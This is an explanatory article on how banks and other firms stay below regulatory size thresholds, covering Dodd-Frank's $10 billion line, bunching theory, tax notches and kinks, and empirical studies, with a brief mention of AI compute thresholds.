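# How firms stay below regulatory thresholds, and what this predicts for AI compute thresholds

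## What regulatory thresholds are and how firms respond to them

A regulatory threshold is the value of a measured quantity, such as a firm's assets, staff or users, at which a rule begins to apply. Lawmakers use thresholds to spare small firms the cost of rules that only large firms need. A firm close to a threshold has a reason to stay below it, and may grow more slowly, reorganise or report a smaller figure to do so. Much of the research on this behaviour concerns American banks, for which the best-known threshold is $10 billion in assets.

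*Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a report for the US Congress, gives the example of a bank with $9.9 billion in assets. Without the rules that begin at $10 billion, the bank would do best by making more loans and growing to $10.1 billion. With them, its managers may decide to stay at $9.9 billion.

Congress attached several of those rules to the $10 billion threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a Liberty Street Economics article by Morgan and Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the main ones. A bank that crosses the threshold gets a new supervisor, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which in 2016 enforced nineteen consumer regulations and had a 924-page examiners' manual. The CFPB still supervises banks, thrifts and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, together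 with their affiliates.

The bank also loses income from debit cards. The bank that issued a card collects a fee on each purchase, at the shop's expense. For banks above $10 billion, the Federal Reserve caps that fee at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, under the Durbin Amendment, part of Dodd-Frank. The cap on a $50 purchase is 23.5 cents. Morgan and Yang put the cap at about half the average fee before 2011. A federal appeals court ruled on October 26, 2026 that the Federal Reserve must rewrite the cap, according to KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026), but the current cap applies at least until the Federal Reserve has had a chance to appeal. If the truck stop that sued gets the lower fees it wants, crossing $10 billion will cost a bank more than it does now.

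Banks with just over $10 billion in assets no longer have to run their own stress tests, in which a bank forecasts its revenue, losses and capital under bad economic scenarios. In 2010 Congress required these tests of banks above $10 billion, and in 2018 it raised the threshold. The 2026 tests of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, cover only institutions above $250 billion, as Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) reports. But the 2018 law also gave banks new reasons to stay under $10 billion. Below that threshold, a bank that does little trading is exempt from the Volcker Rule, which bans trading for the bank's own profit, and a bank with enough capital can meet one simple ratio instead of all the other capital requirements.

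### Why lawmakers draw fixed lines, and what the lines cost

Instead of setting a threshold, regulators can use a standard, under which officials examine each firm and decide whether it needs the stricter treatment. That takes staff and time, and the firm can contest the result. With a $10 billion threshold, anyone can tell from a bank's balance sheet whether the rule covers it, and the bank can see years ahead when it will be covered. Labonte and Perkins add that a test with one criterion gives a bank fewer ways to restructure itself to avoid the stricter treatment than a test with many.

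Measuring size also makes some sense. Compliance has fixed costs, so hiring one more accountant is a bigger burden for a bank with twenty employees than for one with whole departments of accountants. Small banks also tend to hold fewer derivatives and more capital. But size is only loosely correlated with the kind of bank it is. The FDIC defines a community bank by what it does and where. At the end of 2020, ten banks with more than $10 billion in assets met that definition, including one with almost $23 billion, while 52 banks with less than $1.74 billion did not.

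*Regulatory Tripwires*, a 2026 white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, opposes most of the current thresholds. It cites the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank as proof that assets are an imperfect proxy for risk. But the bank had roughly $200 billion in assets, in a range where the 2018 law had allowed lighter rules, so its failure could equally be a sign that Congress had set the threshold too high.

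The second cost comes from the jump at a threshold. Lawmakers who set several thresholds create tiers, which are the ranges between thresholds where a firm's duties stay the same as it grows. Labonte and Perkins found US bank thresholds at many sizes between $48 million and $700 billion. Moving from one tier to the next can have a cliff effect, meaning that a tiny increase in size causes a large jump in duties or costs. The debit-fee cap has this effect because it covers all of the bank's debit transactions, including those it was already handling when it had $9.9 billion in assets.

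Economists call a threshold a notch if a firm's total cost jumps when it crosses, and a kink if only the cost of each further unit changes. An income-tax bracket is a kink, since a person who earns one dollar over the threshold pays the higher rate only on that dollar. Notches give firms a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold, and many thresholds in banking, labour and platform law are notches.

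The size of the notch depends on the bank. ICLE cites an estimate by the economists Alvero, Ando and Xiao that crossing $10 billion costs a bank about 0.41% of its annual profit, or about $410,000 for a bank earning $100 million a year. According to ICLE, this estimate excludes lost debit fees. Those fees may well be the larger cost for a bank with many ordinary customers. Federal Reserve economists estimate that banks above the threshold together lose about $10 billion a year in debit fees. A bank that lends mostly to companies and issues few cards would lose much less.

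If many firms stop short of a threshold, there will be more firms just below it, and fewer just above it, than a smooth size distribution would contain. This pattern is called bunching. Morgan and Yang found it among banks at $10 billion in assets after 2010. They were unsure whether it was bad, because if very large banks endanger the financial system, a rule that discourages banks from growing does some good. That argument is persuasive for banks with hundreds of billions in assets. They acknowledge that it is not very persuasive at $10 billion, because nobody thinks the failure of a bank that size would bring down the system.

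Labonte and Perkins outline a softer threshold, under which a bank that grew past $10 billion would keep its exemption if trading assets made up less than 5% of its total assets and its capital ratio was at least 9%. The drawback, which they had already noted, is that each added criterion gives banks another figure to adjust.

A fixed threshold also covers more firms every year, without anyone having decided that it should, unless lawmakers index it to prices or to the size of the economy. US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1970, and ICLE calculates that the same sum would exceed $80,000 today.

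### Ways of staying below a line

The simplest way to stay below a threshold is to grow more slowly. A bank can lawfully turn away deposits or make fewer loans, and a manufacturer can leave a post unfilled. Slower growth and asset sales are both real responses, meaning that they change what the firm does. Some banks instead wait just under the threshold and then merge, so that they cross it by billions at once and spread the new costs over a much larger business.

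Splitting a firm in two is lawful in most fields, but it often doesn't keep the firm below a threshold. Many laws contain an aggregation rule, which adds up the figures of companies under common control before comparing the total with the threshold. Some laws forbid splits made to avoid a threshold. The CFPB instead supervises every bank affiliated with one above its threshold, whatever the affiliate's size. CFPB (2026) lists BMO Harris Central, which had $8.2 million in assets, because its affiliate BMO Bank had $252 billion.

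Shifting activity to an entity that the rule does not count works better when the entity is truly separate. A financial technology company that wants to offer a debit card can have a bank below $10 billion issue it. The fee cap then does not apply, and the two can share the higher fee. ICLE describes arrangements of this kind as largely a product of the threshold. They are lawful, and no bank has to shrink. Banks far above the line look for exits too: in July 2026 some of the largest were reportedly considering the purchase of a debit card network as a way round the cap, according to Pizzolato (2026), in *Can banks skirt the Durbin Amendment by owning a debit network?*

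Window dressing is a temporary change in a measured figure around the date the firm reports it. For example, a bank may let short-term loans mature in the last days of December and make new ones in January. The reported figure is accurate on that date, so the practice is generally lawful if the transactions are genuine and no specific rule forbids it, although supervisors dislike it. Whether it helps depends on how the rule measures size. Some US bank rules use an average over four quarters, and the stress-test duty began only after four consecutive quarters above $10 billion. EagleBank was on the CFPB's list with $9.90 billion in assets at the end of March 2026, so a single quarter below $10 billion evidently does not always take a bank off the list.

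A firm can also misreport, giving the regulator a false figure without changing its activity. This is unlawful. For example, an American banker who knowingly makes a false entry to deceive a bank regulator commits a federal crime. Honest errors and generous readings of a vague definition can resemble misreporting, which is one reason the cases that reach investigators are hard to classify.

A firm can also accept a threshold but dispute what counts toward it. It may argue before a regulator or court that certain assets, workers or users should be excluded, or that the authority has counted them twice. Such challenges are lawful, and the firm is sometimes right.

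Finally, firms lobby to change the thresholds. This too is lawful, within the rules on bribery and disclosure, and in banking it is currently going well. Mondres (2026), in *End the static around bank asset thresholds*, argues for the American Bankers Association that a $10 billion bank was larger relative to the economy in 2010 than it is now. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed raising one of its $10 billion thresholds, which affects how it prices deposit insurance, to $30 billion. In July the House of Representatives passed a package with a process for updating and indexing many thresholds, though it would need 60 votes in the Senate, as Williams (2026) noted in *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*. A separate Senate bill would raise the debit-fee threshold to account for inflation since October 2009. Its sponsors argue that the threshold now catches community banks that Congress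 never meant to cover, according to CU Times' *Cruz Britt bill would raise Durbin cap threshold for community banks* (2026). About 80 banks were above that threshold when Dodd-Frank passed.

Whether a response is legal is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A firm that files a false report and a firm that lawfully dips below the threshold at year-end both remain as risky as before for most of the year. A firm that sells assets may become safer, or may only move the risk to an unsupervised buyer.

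### The authorities that draw and apply the lines

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, applies stricter rules to them as they grow, and sets the cap on debit card fees.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres. Its standards have no legal force until member countries write them into their own rules. The committee designed the score that identifies global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the banks whose failure would most endanger the financial system. A G-SIB must hold extra capital, called a capital surcharge, which rises in steps with its score. Each step is a separate threshold.

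Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), chaired by the Treasury Secretary, in 2010. The council can place a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision as systemically important. Such a company is called a nonbank SIFI (systemically important financial institution). A designation is a formal decision like this one, in which an authority puts a firm, a service or a model into a regulated tier.

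The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, designates large online platforms under two laws that rely partly on user counts. It also supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

That act is one of several AI laws that now use training compute as a threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A firm can calculate this number and plan around it, as a bank can with its assets. Both numbers are proxies for something harder to measure, which for compute is what the model can do and how dangerous that might be.

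### The kinds of evidence and their limits

Most studies of avoidance start from size distributions. Researchers count the firms in narrow bands on either side of a threshold and look for bunching. This method requires many firms. Morgan and Yang could not draw systematic conclusions about the $50 billion threshold because only a handful of banking groups were near it. Even when bunching is clear, researchers cannot tell from it whether the firms stayed small or only reported that they had.

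Comparing data sources can distinguish firms that misreport their size from firms that actually stay small. If a firm has 49 employees in the file that triggers a labour law and 53 in its payroll records, someone has misreported a figure. The comparison requires a second source that defines an employee in the same way and that the firm had no reason to falsify, and such pairs are rare. Reporting-date studies compare a bank's figures at the end of a quarter or year with those in between. They detect only temporary cuts, and customers' own year-end habits can produce similar dips.

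When there are few firms to study, researchers fall back on case histories of companies that restructured to leave a regulatory tier. These are detailed, but a company that sells a division usually has several reasons, and its executives choose which one to give in public. Court records include the arguments about definitions, but they cover only the firms that chose to litigate, and the lawyers on each side present the facts that help them.

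Comparisons of rule designs, such as using one day's figure versus an average, come closest to answering legislators' questions. But rules seldom differ in only one feature, so it is hard to tell which feature made the difference. Researchers who study outcomes examine whether avoidance left the public less safe. They have to estimate what would have happened without the threshold, and the answer can depend heavily on which firms they use for comparison.

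## What economic theory predicts near a threshold

Economists developed the theory of bunching to study income tax and later applied it to firms. In the version for banks, each bank has a preferred size, at which one more dollar of assets would add nothing to its profit. Some banks prefer to be larger than others because they can raise deposits more cheaply. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) assumes that without thresholds, the number of banks would fall smoothly as size increases.

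Suppose a law imposes a yearly cost on every bank with more than $10 billion in assets. This makes no difference to a bank that prefers $8 billion. A bank that prefers more than $10 billion can stop just below the threshold, or it can pay the cost and grow to its preferred size. Growing only part of the way would make no sense, because the bank would pay the full cost for part of the gain. The bank therefore stays below the threshold if growing to its preferred size would add less to its yearly profit than the law would cost it.

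Suppose crossing the threshold costs $4 million a year, close to Alvero and colleagues' estimate of what Dodd-Frank costs a bank with $50 billion in assets. For a bank that prefers $12 billion, the first dollar above the threshold earns 0.4 cents a year, each further dollar earns slightly less, and the last earns nothing. The average is 0.2 cents, so the $2 billion above the threshold earns $4 million a year, exactly the cost of crossing. This bank does equally well at the threshold or at $12 billion, and economists call it the marginal buncher.

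Banks that prefer to be closer to the threshold have fewer dollars to add, and each of those dollars earns less on average. The gain from growing therefore rises with the square of the distance between the threshold and the preferred size. In this example, the gain in millions of dollars is the square of the distance in billions:

| Preferred size | Yearly gain from growing past $10 billion | What the bank does if crossing costs $4 million |
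|---|---|---|
| $10.1 billion | $10,000 | Stays below |
| $11 billion | $1 million | Stays below |
| $12 billion | $4 million | Either |
| $13 billion | $9 million | Crosses |

Banks that would otherwise choose to hold between $10 billion and $12 billion in assets all stay just below the $10 billion threshold. This causes bunching below the threshold and leaves a gap above it, with no banks in that range.

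Alvero and colleagues treat the cost as a share of profit instead of a fixed sum. In their model, a bank whose preferred size is *r* times the threshold loses a share of its profit equal to 1 − (1 + ln *r*)/*r* by staying below it. That share is about 0.4% for a bank that would like to be 10% above the threshold, and 1.5% for one that would like to be 20% above it. Because banks lose so little by stopping slightly short of their preferred size, even a fairly cheap rule can keep a noticeable number of them below the threshold.

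### Notches and kinks

The $4 million cost is a notch because a bank's total cost jumps at the threshold. Suppose the law instead charged banks 0.1 cents a year for each dollar of assets above $10 billion. A bank would then grow until the next dollar earned less than 0.1 cents, which in this example happens $500 million short of its preferred size. Banks that prefer between $10 billion and $10.5 billion would stop at the threshold, but a bank that prefers $10.6 billion would grow to $10.1 billion. This kind of charge is a kink, and it produces some bunching at the threshold but no gap above it.

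In practice, kinks often produce no visible bunching. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, detected bunching at only two kinks in the US income tax schedule. One is the income where tax first becomes due. The other is the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings, and only the self-employed bunched there.

Notches had much stronger effects in Pakistan, where moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Using tax records for 2006 to 2008, Kleven and Waseem (2012) found in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* that self-employed people bunched below every notch. At 300,000 rupees, for example, their tax rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, so earning one more rupee added about 7,500 rupees in tax. Someone who earned 305,000 rupees could have worked less and kept more by earning 300,000.

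In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose an alternative tax schedule, which in effect replaced each of their notches with kinks at other incomes. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced little or none. This is good evidence that notches cause more bunching than kinks do, since the tax and the taxpayers were largely the same. However, the data covered only the first year of the reform, and some people may have needed longer to react to the kinks.

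### Estimating the distribution without the threshold

To measure bunching, researchers need to know how many firms there would have been at each size without the threshold. They cannot observe this counterfactual distribution, so they estimate it from firms farther from the threshold. Kleven and Waseem sorted taxpayers into bins 100 rupees wide and counted the people in each. They excluded the bins around each notch, where the tax had clearly changed people's choices, fitted a smooth curve to the rest, and extended it across the excluded bins. There were more people just below the notch than the curve implied, and fewer just above it.

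The size of the excess also shows how far above the threshold the marginal buncher would like to be. Suppose the curve implies three banks in each $1 billion range of assets, and researchers count six more banks than expected just below $10 billion. Those six must have come from the range extending about $2 billion above the threshold, so the marginal buncher prefers about $12 billion. If the researchers know how profit varies with size, they can use that preferred size to calculate that crossing costs $4 million.

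Alvero and colleagues use the same logic to estimate the cost of regulation, but with a statistical model instead of the fitted curve. This approach avoids relying on banks' own cost estimates, which banks have a reason to exaggerate when they want a rule repealed.

Real distributions don't fully match the model, because changing size takes effort and some people don't know about the threshold. In Pakistan, 50% to 80% of the self-employed people whose incomes were just above a notch had not moved below it, although they would have been better off earning less. Among wage earners, the share was about 90%. Kleven and Waseem used these shares to correct their estimates. When 80% of people don't respond, bunching is one fifth of what it would be if everyone did.

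Adjustment costs also make bunching slow to appear and slow to fade. *Bunching and Adjustment Costs* studies tax reforms in Cyprus that created kinks and later removed them, and finds that adjustment costs weakened the response both times. A size distribution may therefore partly reflect a rule that no longer exists.

Even firms that respond to a threshold cannot always hit an exact size. A bank's deposits change daily, so banks that aim for the threshold end up scattered around it. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting people and firms choose only from a limited set of incomes. In the model, a kink produces a peak with wide tails on both sides, and a notch produces a lopsided peak, with many firms below the threshold and a few still just above it.

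This scatter makes the excess look smaller under the standard method, because some of the scattered firms fall outside the range that researchers set aside and pull the fitted curve up. In simulations by Anagol and colleagues, the method underestimated how strongly people respond to taxes by as much as half. They also found that South African firms treated the lowest tax kink as if it were a notch. The firms may have disliked the bother of paying any tax, or misunderstood how the higher rate worked. If so, firms respond to the burden they expect, which may differ from the one lawmakers intended.

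### Objections to the method

The most serious objection is that researchers cannot observe the counterfactual distribution. Many firms may be at a threshold because firms respond strongly to the rule, or because many would have preferred sizes slightly above it. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) show in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that researchers cannot use the amount of bunching to distinguish between these explanations without making assumptions about unobserved preferences. In the bank example, six extra banks could come from a $2 billion range with three banks per billion, or from a $1 billion range with six per billion. The first implies that crossing the threshold costs $4 million, and the second implies $1 million.

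Real data do not contain clean gaps, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, so the width of the gap above a notch cannot settle the matter as it could in theory. Alvero and colleagues tried a different assumption about the distribution of bank sizes and got similar results. This is only partly reassuring, because the alternative distribution is also a smooth curve and so also assumes that nothing unusual happens near the threshold.

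The objection weakens estimates of cost much more than it weakens the claim that firms avoid thresholds. It would be a strange coincidence if many banks came to prefer having slightly more than $10 billion in assets just as Congress attached new rules to that figure. Researchers can also compare firms that face different thresholds, or the same firms before and after a threshold changes. Blomquist and colleagues show that such comparisons can identify how strongly people respond, if their preferences stay the same.

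A second problem is that people tend to report round numbers, and lawmakers tend to set thresholds at them. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in multiples of 1,000 rupees, and the tax notches were also at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem dealt with this by measuring how many people reported similar round numbers that had no effect on tax. Alvero and colleagues looked for an excess of banks at $20 billion and $40 billion in assets, where no important rule began, and found none.

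Thresholds that move provide a better test. Colombian public agencies may use quicker procedures for purchases below certain values, which depend on the agency's budget and change every January with the minimum wage. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) found 49,631 more purchases just below the lower threshold than a smooth distribution would contain. The excess vanished when they used the previous year's threshold instead. It would have remained if officials simply liked round numbers. They also estimated how many purchases to expect without the threshold by looking at purchases of the same value in the same year by agencies with other thresholds, and got similar figures.

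Several rules may also begin at the same threshold, as they did at $10 billion after 2010. Bunching then reflects their combined cost, and researchers need more information to divide it among the rules. In principle, an estimate from bunching should include lost debit fees, although ICLE interprets the estimate by Alvero and colleagues as excluding them.

Finally, there may be too few firms near a threshold to measure bunching reliably. If researchers expect six banks in a range, they will often find four or eight by chance. In *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, Huang (2026) studied small kinks, where few people bunch. If nobody bunches in a sample, a common formula gives an estimate of zero with no margin of error, even when people do respond to the kink. Huang proposes a method that avoids this mistake, but its margins of error can be very wide. Notches attract more firms than kinks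 do, but a threshold with only a handful of firms near it has a similar problem.

### Splitting one cliff into four steps

Lawmakers can soften a notch by splitting it into smaller ones. Suppose they replace the $4 million cost at $10 billion with four $1 million costs, at $10 billion, $15 billion, $20 billion and $25 billion. Assume again that the gain from growing, in millions, is the square of the distance in billions, and that there are three banks for every $1 billion of preferred size.

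At each threshold, a bank now stays below only if growing would gain it less than $1 million. This applies to banks that would otherwise choose a size up to $1 billion above the threshold, compared with $2 billion before. A quarter of the cost halves the range because the gain from growing is proportional to the square of the distance between the bank's preferred size and the threshold. The four ranges together span $4 billion, twice the width of the original range.

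| | One step of $4 million | Four steps of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each affected range | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Total width | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Banks that stay below a threshold | 6 | 12 |
| Average profit forgone per bank | $1.33 million | $0.33 million |
| Total profit forgone | $8 million | $4 million |
| Total assets forgone | $6 billion | $6 billion |

When a cost is split into four equal steps, twice as many banks hold back, but each gives up a quarter as much profit on average, so the total loss halves. More generally, splitting a cost into *n* equal steps multiplies the number of affected banks by the square root of *n* and divides the total profit forgone by the square root of *n*. The total growth that banks forgo does not change.

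An official who counted the banks just below thresholds would conclude that such a reform had made things worse. Forgone profit is a better measure of the harm to banks. In this example, though, officials should not expect the reform to reduce the amount of lost lending.

The result holds only if the steps are far enough apart. If all four were within $1 billion of each other, the affected ranges would overlap, and a bank might stay below several thresholds at once. Large banks are rarer than small ones, so the upper steps would affect fewer banks than the table implies. A bank with $12 billion in assets would also now bear only a quarter of the original cost, presumably because it had fewer duties, and lawmakers may not want to reduce those duties.

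### Rules that depend on a secondary attribute

Many rules target one characteristic of a firm or product but set the requirement according to another. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) calls this attribute-based regulation. Its main example is the Japanese fuel-economy standard, which lets heavier cars burn more fuel. The required fuel economy falls in steps as weight increases, so a carmaker whose model is slightly too light for the next step can get an easier target by adding a few kilograms.

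Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. More than twice as many models were at the weights where a step began as at neighbouring weights, and when the government moved the steps, the bunching moved with them. Heavier cars use more fuel, which the standard was meant to reduce, and are more dangerous to other people on the road. Ito and Sallee put the resulting loss at roughly $1 billion a year.

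In Ito and Sallee's theory, a rule whose strictness depends on an attribute works like a subsidy for that attribute. The resulting waste grows with the square of the implied subsidy and is larger when firms can change the attribute easily. Ito and Sallee apply the same reasoning to laws that exempt small firms, which in effect subsidize staying small.

Firms have this incentive whether or not the measured attribute causes the harm. If the attribute is only a rough sign of harm, a firm can stay below the threshold and keep doing what causes the harm. Government purchasing in Colombia is an extreme case. A contract's initial estimated value determines the purchasing procedure, but buyers can later increase the contract by up to half. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that 46% of the purchases that officials had kept below the threshold for open tenders ended up above it.

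There is still a good argument for varying rules by size or weight. Under a single fuel standard, each extra unit of fuel economy would cost makers of heavy cars much more than makers of light ones, and an easier target for heavy cars narrows that gap. Ito and Sallee conclude that if firms cannot trade compliance credits, some variation is worthwhile, but not enough to equalise the costs fully. They also accept that a secondary attribute can be useful when regulators cannot target the harm directly, as often happens in banking.

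### Testable predictions

The model predicts more bunching where crossing costs more, but the increase is less than proportional. If the cost quadruples, the affected range only doubles. The Pakistani notches fit the general pattern. There was more bunching at 300,000 rupees, where the tax rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, than at 200,000, where it rose by one.

Bunching should also be greater where firms can easily adjust the measured quantity. Japanese carmakers could set a car's weight to within 10 kilograms, and their models bunched very sharply. A bank can use window dressing to shrink its assets for a few days, whereas a manufacturer that wants fewer employees has to dismiss people or stop hiring. Other things equal, thresholds based on one day's assets should produce more bunching than thresholds based on staff.

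Weak verification should have a similar effect, because it makes misreporting easier. In Pakistan, employers report most wages to the tax authority, but the self-employed report their own income, and they bunched much more. They also have more freedom to change how much they work, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of verification. Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with the wages that employers reported, and estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings. Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could explain why only the self-employed bunched at the American tax credit.

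Bunching should appear only after a rule takes effect and should move or disappear when lawmakers change or abolish the threshold, although adjustment costs may delay this. Chile abolished one of its purchasing thresholds in 2024, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no bunching at that threshold afterwards.

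## Bank sizes around the US asset thresholds

The most detailed study of bunching among American banks concerns a threshold of only $250 million in assets, because the United States has far more small banks than large ones. Regulators introduced the threshold in 1995, when they reformed their examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law meant to get banks to lend throughout the communities where they operate, including poorer neighbourhoods.

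### The $250 million threshold

After the reform, examiners visited a small bank about every five years and looked only at its lending. They visited a large bank every two years and also tested its investments and branch network. Large banks also had to disclose where they made their small-business loans. A bank counted as small if it had less than $250 million in assets on December 31 of either of the previous two years.

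Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, studied the year-end reports of about 10,300 banks from 1986 to 2004. From 1996 on, the number of banks dropped abruptly at $250 million in assets. There was no such drop before the reform, and none at $150 million or $350 million.

Cespedes and colleagues used the distribution of bank sizes from before the reform to estimate what it would have been without the reform. They found 598 more observations than expected between $200 million and $250 million, while the usual kind of fitted curve gave an excess of 410. Each observation is one bank in one year, so a bank that stayed just below the threshold from 1996 to 2004 counts nine times, and far fewer than 598 banks may have limited their size to stay below it. Inflation would probably have pushed more banks into this range anyway, so 598 looks somewhat high, but inflation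 would not cause a sudden drop in the number of banks at exactly $250 million.

Cespedes and colleagues studied how banks stayed below the threshold by comparing the growth of banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in assets at the end of 1994 with that of other banks under $350 million. After the reform, the first group's yearly growth fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to the second. That is a large effect, since the average bank in the full sample grew by 5.6% a year after inflation. The estimate is 2.4 points if the comparison includes banks of every size. Growth in the two groups had moved together until the gap opened in 1995.

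The banks near the threshold slowed their cash growth by 6.6 points and their loan growth by 5.2. Balance sheets don't show whether a bank made fewer loans or sold more of them, but mortgage records show which applications it accepted. Cespedes and colleagues examined 1.23 million applications. After the reform, banks near the threshold became 2.2 points less likely, compared with their other applications, to accept those from the poorer borrowers or neighbourhoods the law was supposed to help. Other banks did not increase their lending in the places where the banks near the threshold had been important lenders.

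Counties with many branches of these banks also lost some of their small businesses and independent inventors. In counties where the share of such branches was one standard deviation higher, the share of workplaces with fewer than 20 employees fell by an extra 0.06 percentage points, about two-thirds of a normal year's decline. These county results are less certain than the mortgage results because many other things affect how many small businesses a county has.

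In 2005 regulators freed banks between $250 million and $1 billion from the large-bank tests. The bunching at $250 million disappeared, as theory predicts, but none appeared at $1 billion. One explanation Cespedes and colleagues offer is that banks just under $1 billion had already paid for the staff and reporting systems a large bank needs, so had little to gain by staying small. If so, much of the cost of crossing was one-off. However, they also found that banks near the $250 million threshold earned more on their loans after the change, which fits a continuing cost better, and they could not settle the question. Regulators now raise both thresholds with inflation, so a bank just below one can grow at that rate without crossing. The upper threshold is $1.649 billion in 2026, according to PRIA's *Banks Get New Size Labels Under Inflation-Boosted CRA Thresholds*.

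### Waiting below $10 billion

Far fewer banks have assets near $10 billion, where several Dodd-Frank rules begin. Morgan and Yang's Liberty Street Economics article uses bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter) from roughly the five years on either side of the act. Of those between $9 billion and $11 billion, 48% were below $10 billion before the act and 77% afterwards. The distribution did not shift this way between $7 billion and $9 billion, or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

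Morgan and Yang also tracked banks that already had between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets, and counted how often they crossed $10 billion and stayed above it for four quarters. This happened in 25 of 167 cases (15%) before the act and 16 of 217 (7%) after it. Two column headings in their table were swapped when the article first appeared. Morgan and Yang corrected the error the same day, but early accounts may have the result backwards.

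The 217 cases amount to only about ten banks at any one time, because the same bank is counted again each quarter. Morgan and Yang reported 99% confidence that the distribution had changed, but their test treats each bank-quarter as independent, so that figure is too high. The result is still hard to explain as a general slowdown in banking, which would also have shown up at neighbouring sizes.

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that assets and loans grew more slowly at banks just below the act's thresholds. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) also found that asset growth slowed as banks approached $10 billion, mainly because they took in fewer new deposits. Growth then sped up sharply as they crossed the threshold, mainly because they bought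 other banks. Before crossing, they earned a lower return on their assets, and the banks they bought were larger and riskier than usual.

Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Most banks just below $10 billion seem to have delayed crossing that threshold until they could do so by a wide margin, whereas the simple theory of a notch assumes that each bank chooses one size and keeps it.

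The evidence for this pattern comes from comparing banks of different sizes. When Ballew and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time, their estimates were about as large but too imprecise to rule out chance. The pattern does match what bankers said they were doing. Banking Exchange, a trade publication, reported that First Midwest, a bank approaching the threshold, expected to lose $7 million to $9 million a year in debit fees. Its management would try to time an acquisition around the end of the calendar year to delay that loss, but would not give up a good deal to do so.

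### Did borrowers pay for it?

Researchers disagree about whether the $10 billion threshold affected borrowers. Bouwman and colleagues found that banks just below the thresholds charged more for commercial loans. Ballew and colleagues found no change in small-business lending or in loan rates, and concluded that the banks waiting below the threshold had held back on securities instead. Ballew and colleagues also point out that the higher rates came from syndicated loans, which several lenders share and which are concentrated among the largest banks. The finding on loan growth also depends on the comparison group, since lending by banks between $7 billion and $10 billion grew more slowly than lending by smaller banks but faster than lending by larger ones.

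In *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, Dhasmana (2026) compares the interest rates that banks just above and just below $10 billion in assets charged on small business loans. The US Small Business Administration partly guarantees these loans, which makes the borrowers' risk more alike. Between 2006–2009 and the period from 2012 on, rates just above the threshold rose by 0.86 percentage points relative to rates just below it. Excluding the banks closest to the threshold lowers the estimate to 0.5 points. The average loan in the sample cost 2.83 points more than the prime rate, the benchmark for business loans, so even the lower figure would matter to a small firm.

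There are good reasons to doubt this result. Dhasmana repeated the calculation at $6 billion, $7 billion and $8 billion, where no important rule began, and got estimates between 0.77 and 1 point. These were not statistically significant, but they were about as large as the estimate at the real threshold. The $6 billion calculation used only banks with between about $3.6 billion and $9.9 billion in assets, so none had crossed $10 billion. Something other than the threshold may have been raising rates at larger banks.

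Banks began to bunch below the threshold only after Dodd-Frank, so subtracting the earlier jump also doesn't remove the difference between banks that chose to cross and banks that chose to wait. The results by type of bank are unclear because the increase comes from banks that lend heavily to businesses according to the text, but from banks that lend little to them according to the table's labels.

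### Turning bunching into a cost

Alvero and colleagues estimated what Dodd-Frank cost the banks that crossed its $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. They based the estimate on how bank sizes bunched at those thresholds in quarterly data from mid-2010 to mid-2018. At $50 billion, the act added stricter capital and liquidity requirements, more stress tests and yearly plans for how the bank could be wound up.

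They assumed that without thresholds, bank sizes would follow a power law, in which the number of banks falls by the same proportion each time size doubles. They also assumed that a bank's reported assets scatter randomly around its target size. They then estimated the cost of crossing a threshold, the steepness of the power law and the amount of scatter by finding the combination that made the observed sizes most likely.

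In the best fit, the bank that is indifferent between staying below $10 billion and crossing it would prefer to have about $11 billion in assets if there were no threshold. This implies that crossing costs 0.41% of yearly profit. At $50 billion, the indifferent bank would prefer about $52.4 billion, which implies a further cost of 0.11%. A typical bank with $50 billion in assets earned about $800 million a year, so the two costs together came to 0.52% of profit, or $4.16 million, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers.

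The $50 billion estimate is based on few banks, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.2%. The $10 billion estimate is much more certain. When Alvero and colleagues applied the method to the years before Dodd-Frank, they found almost no cost at $10 billion and no statistically significant cost at $50 billion. In the year and a half after Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost to zero at $50 billion.

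Banks usually give much higher figures than the bunching estimates. A magazine's survey of ten banks put the cost of Dodd-Frank at 9.9% of profits, and three other estimates that Alvero and colleagues collected ranged from 0.9% to 1.8%. Exaggeration probably explains part of the gap, but an estimate for the whole act can also include rules that apply to banks of every size, while bunching estimates cover only the extra cost of crossing a threshold.

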